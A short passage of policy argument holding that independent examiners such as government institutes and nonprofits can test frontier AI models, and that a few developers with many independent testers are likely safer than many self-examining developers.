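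Much of the benefit of mutual checking is available even if few companies build frontier models. A government institute or a nonprofit can test a model without training a competing one, and it has less reason than a rival to exaggerate a fault or steal a technique. Rivals still bring different tests, and expertise that outsiders often lack. But a few frontier developers with many capable examiners would probably be safer against catastrophic accidents than many developers who mostly examine themselves, provided that some examiners don't depend on the developers or on a single government.
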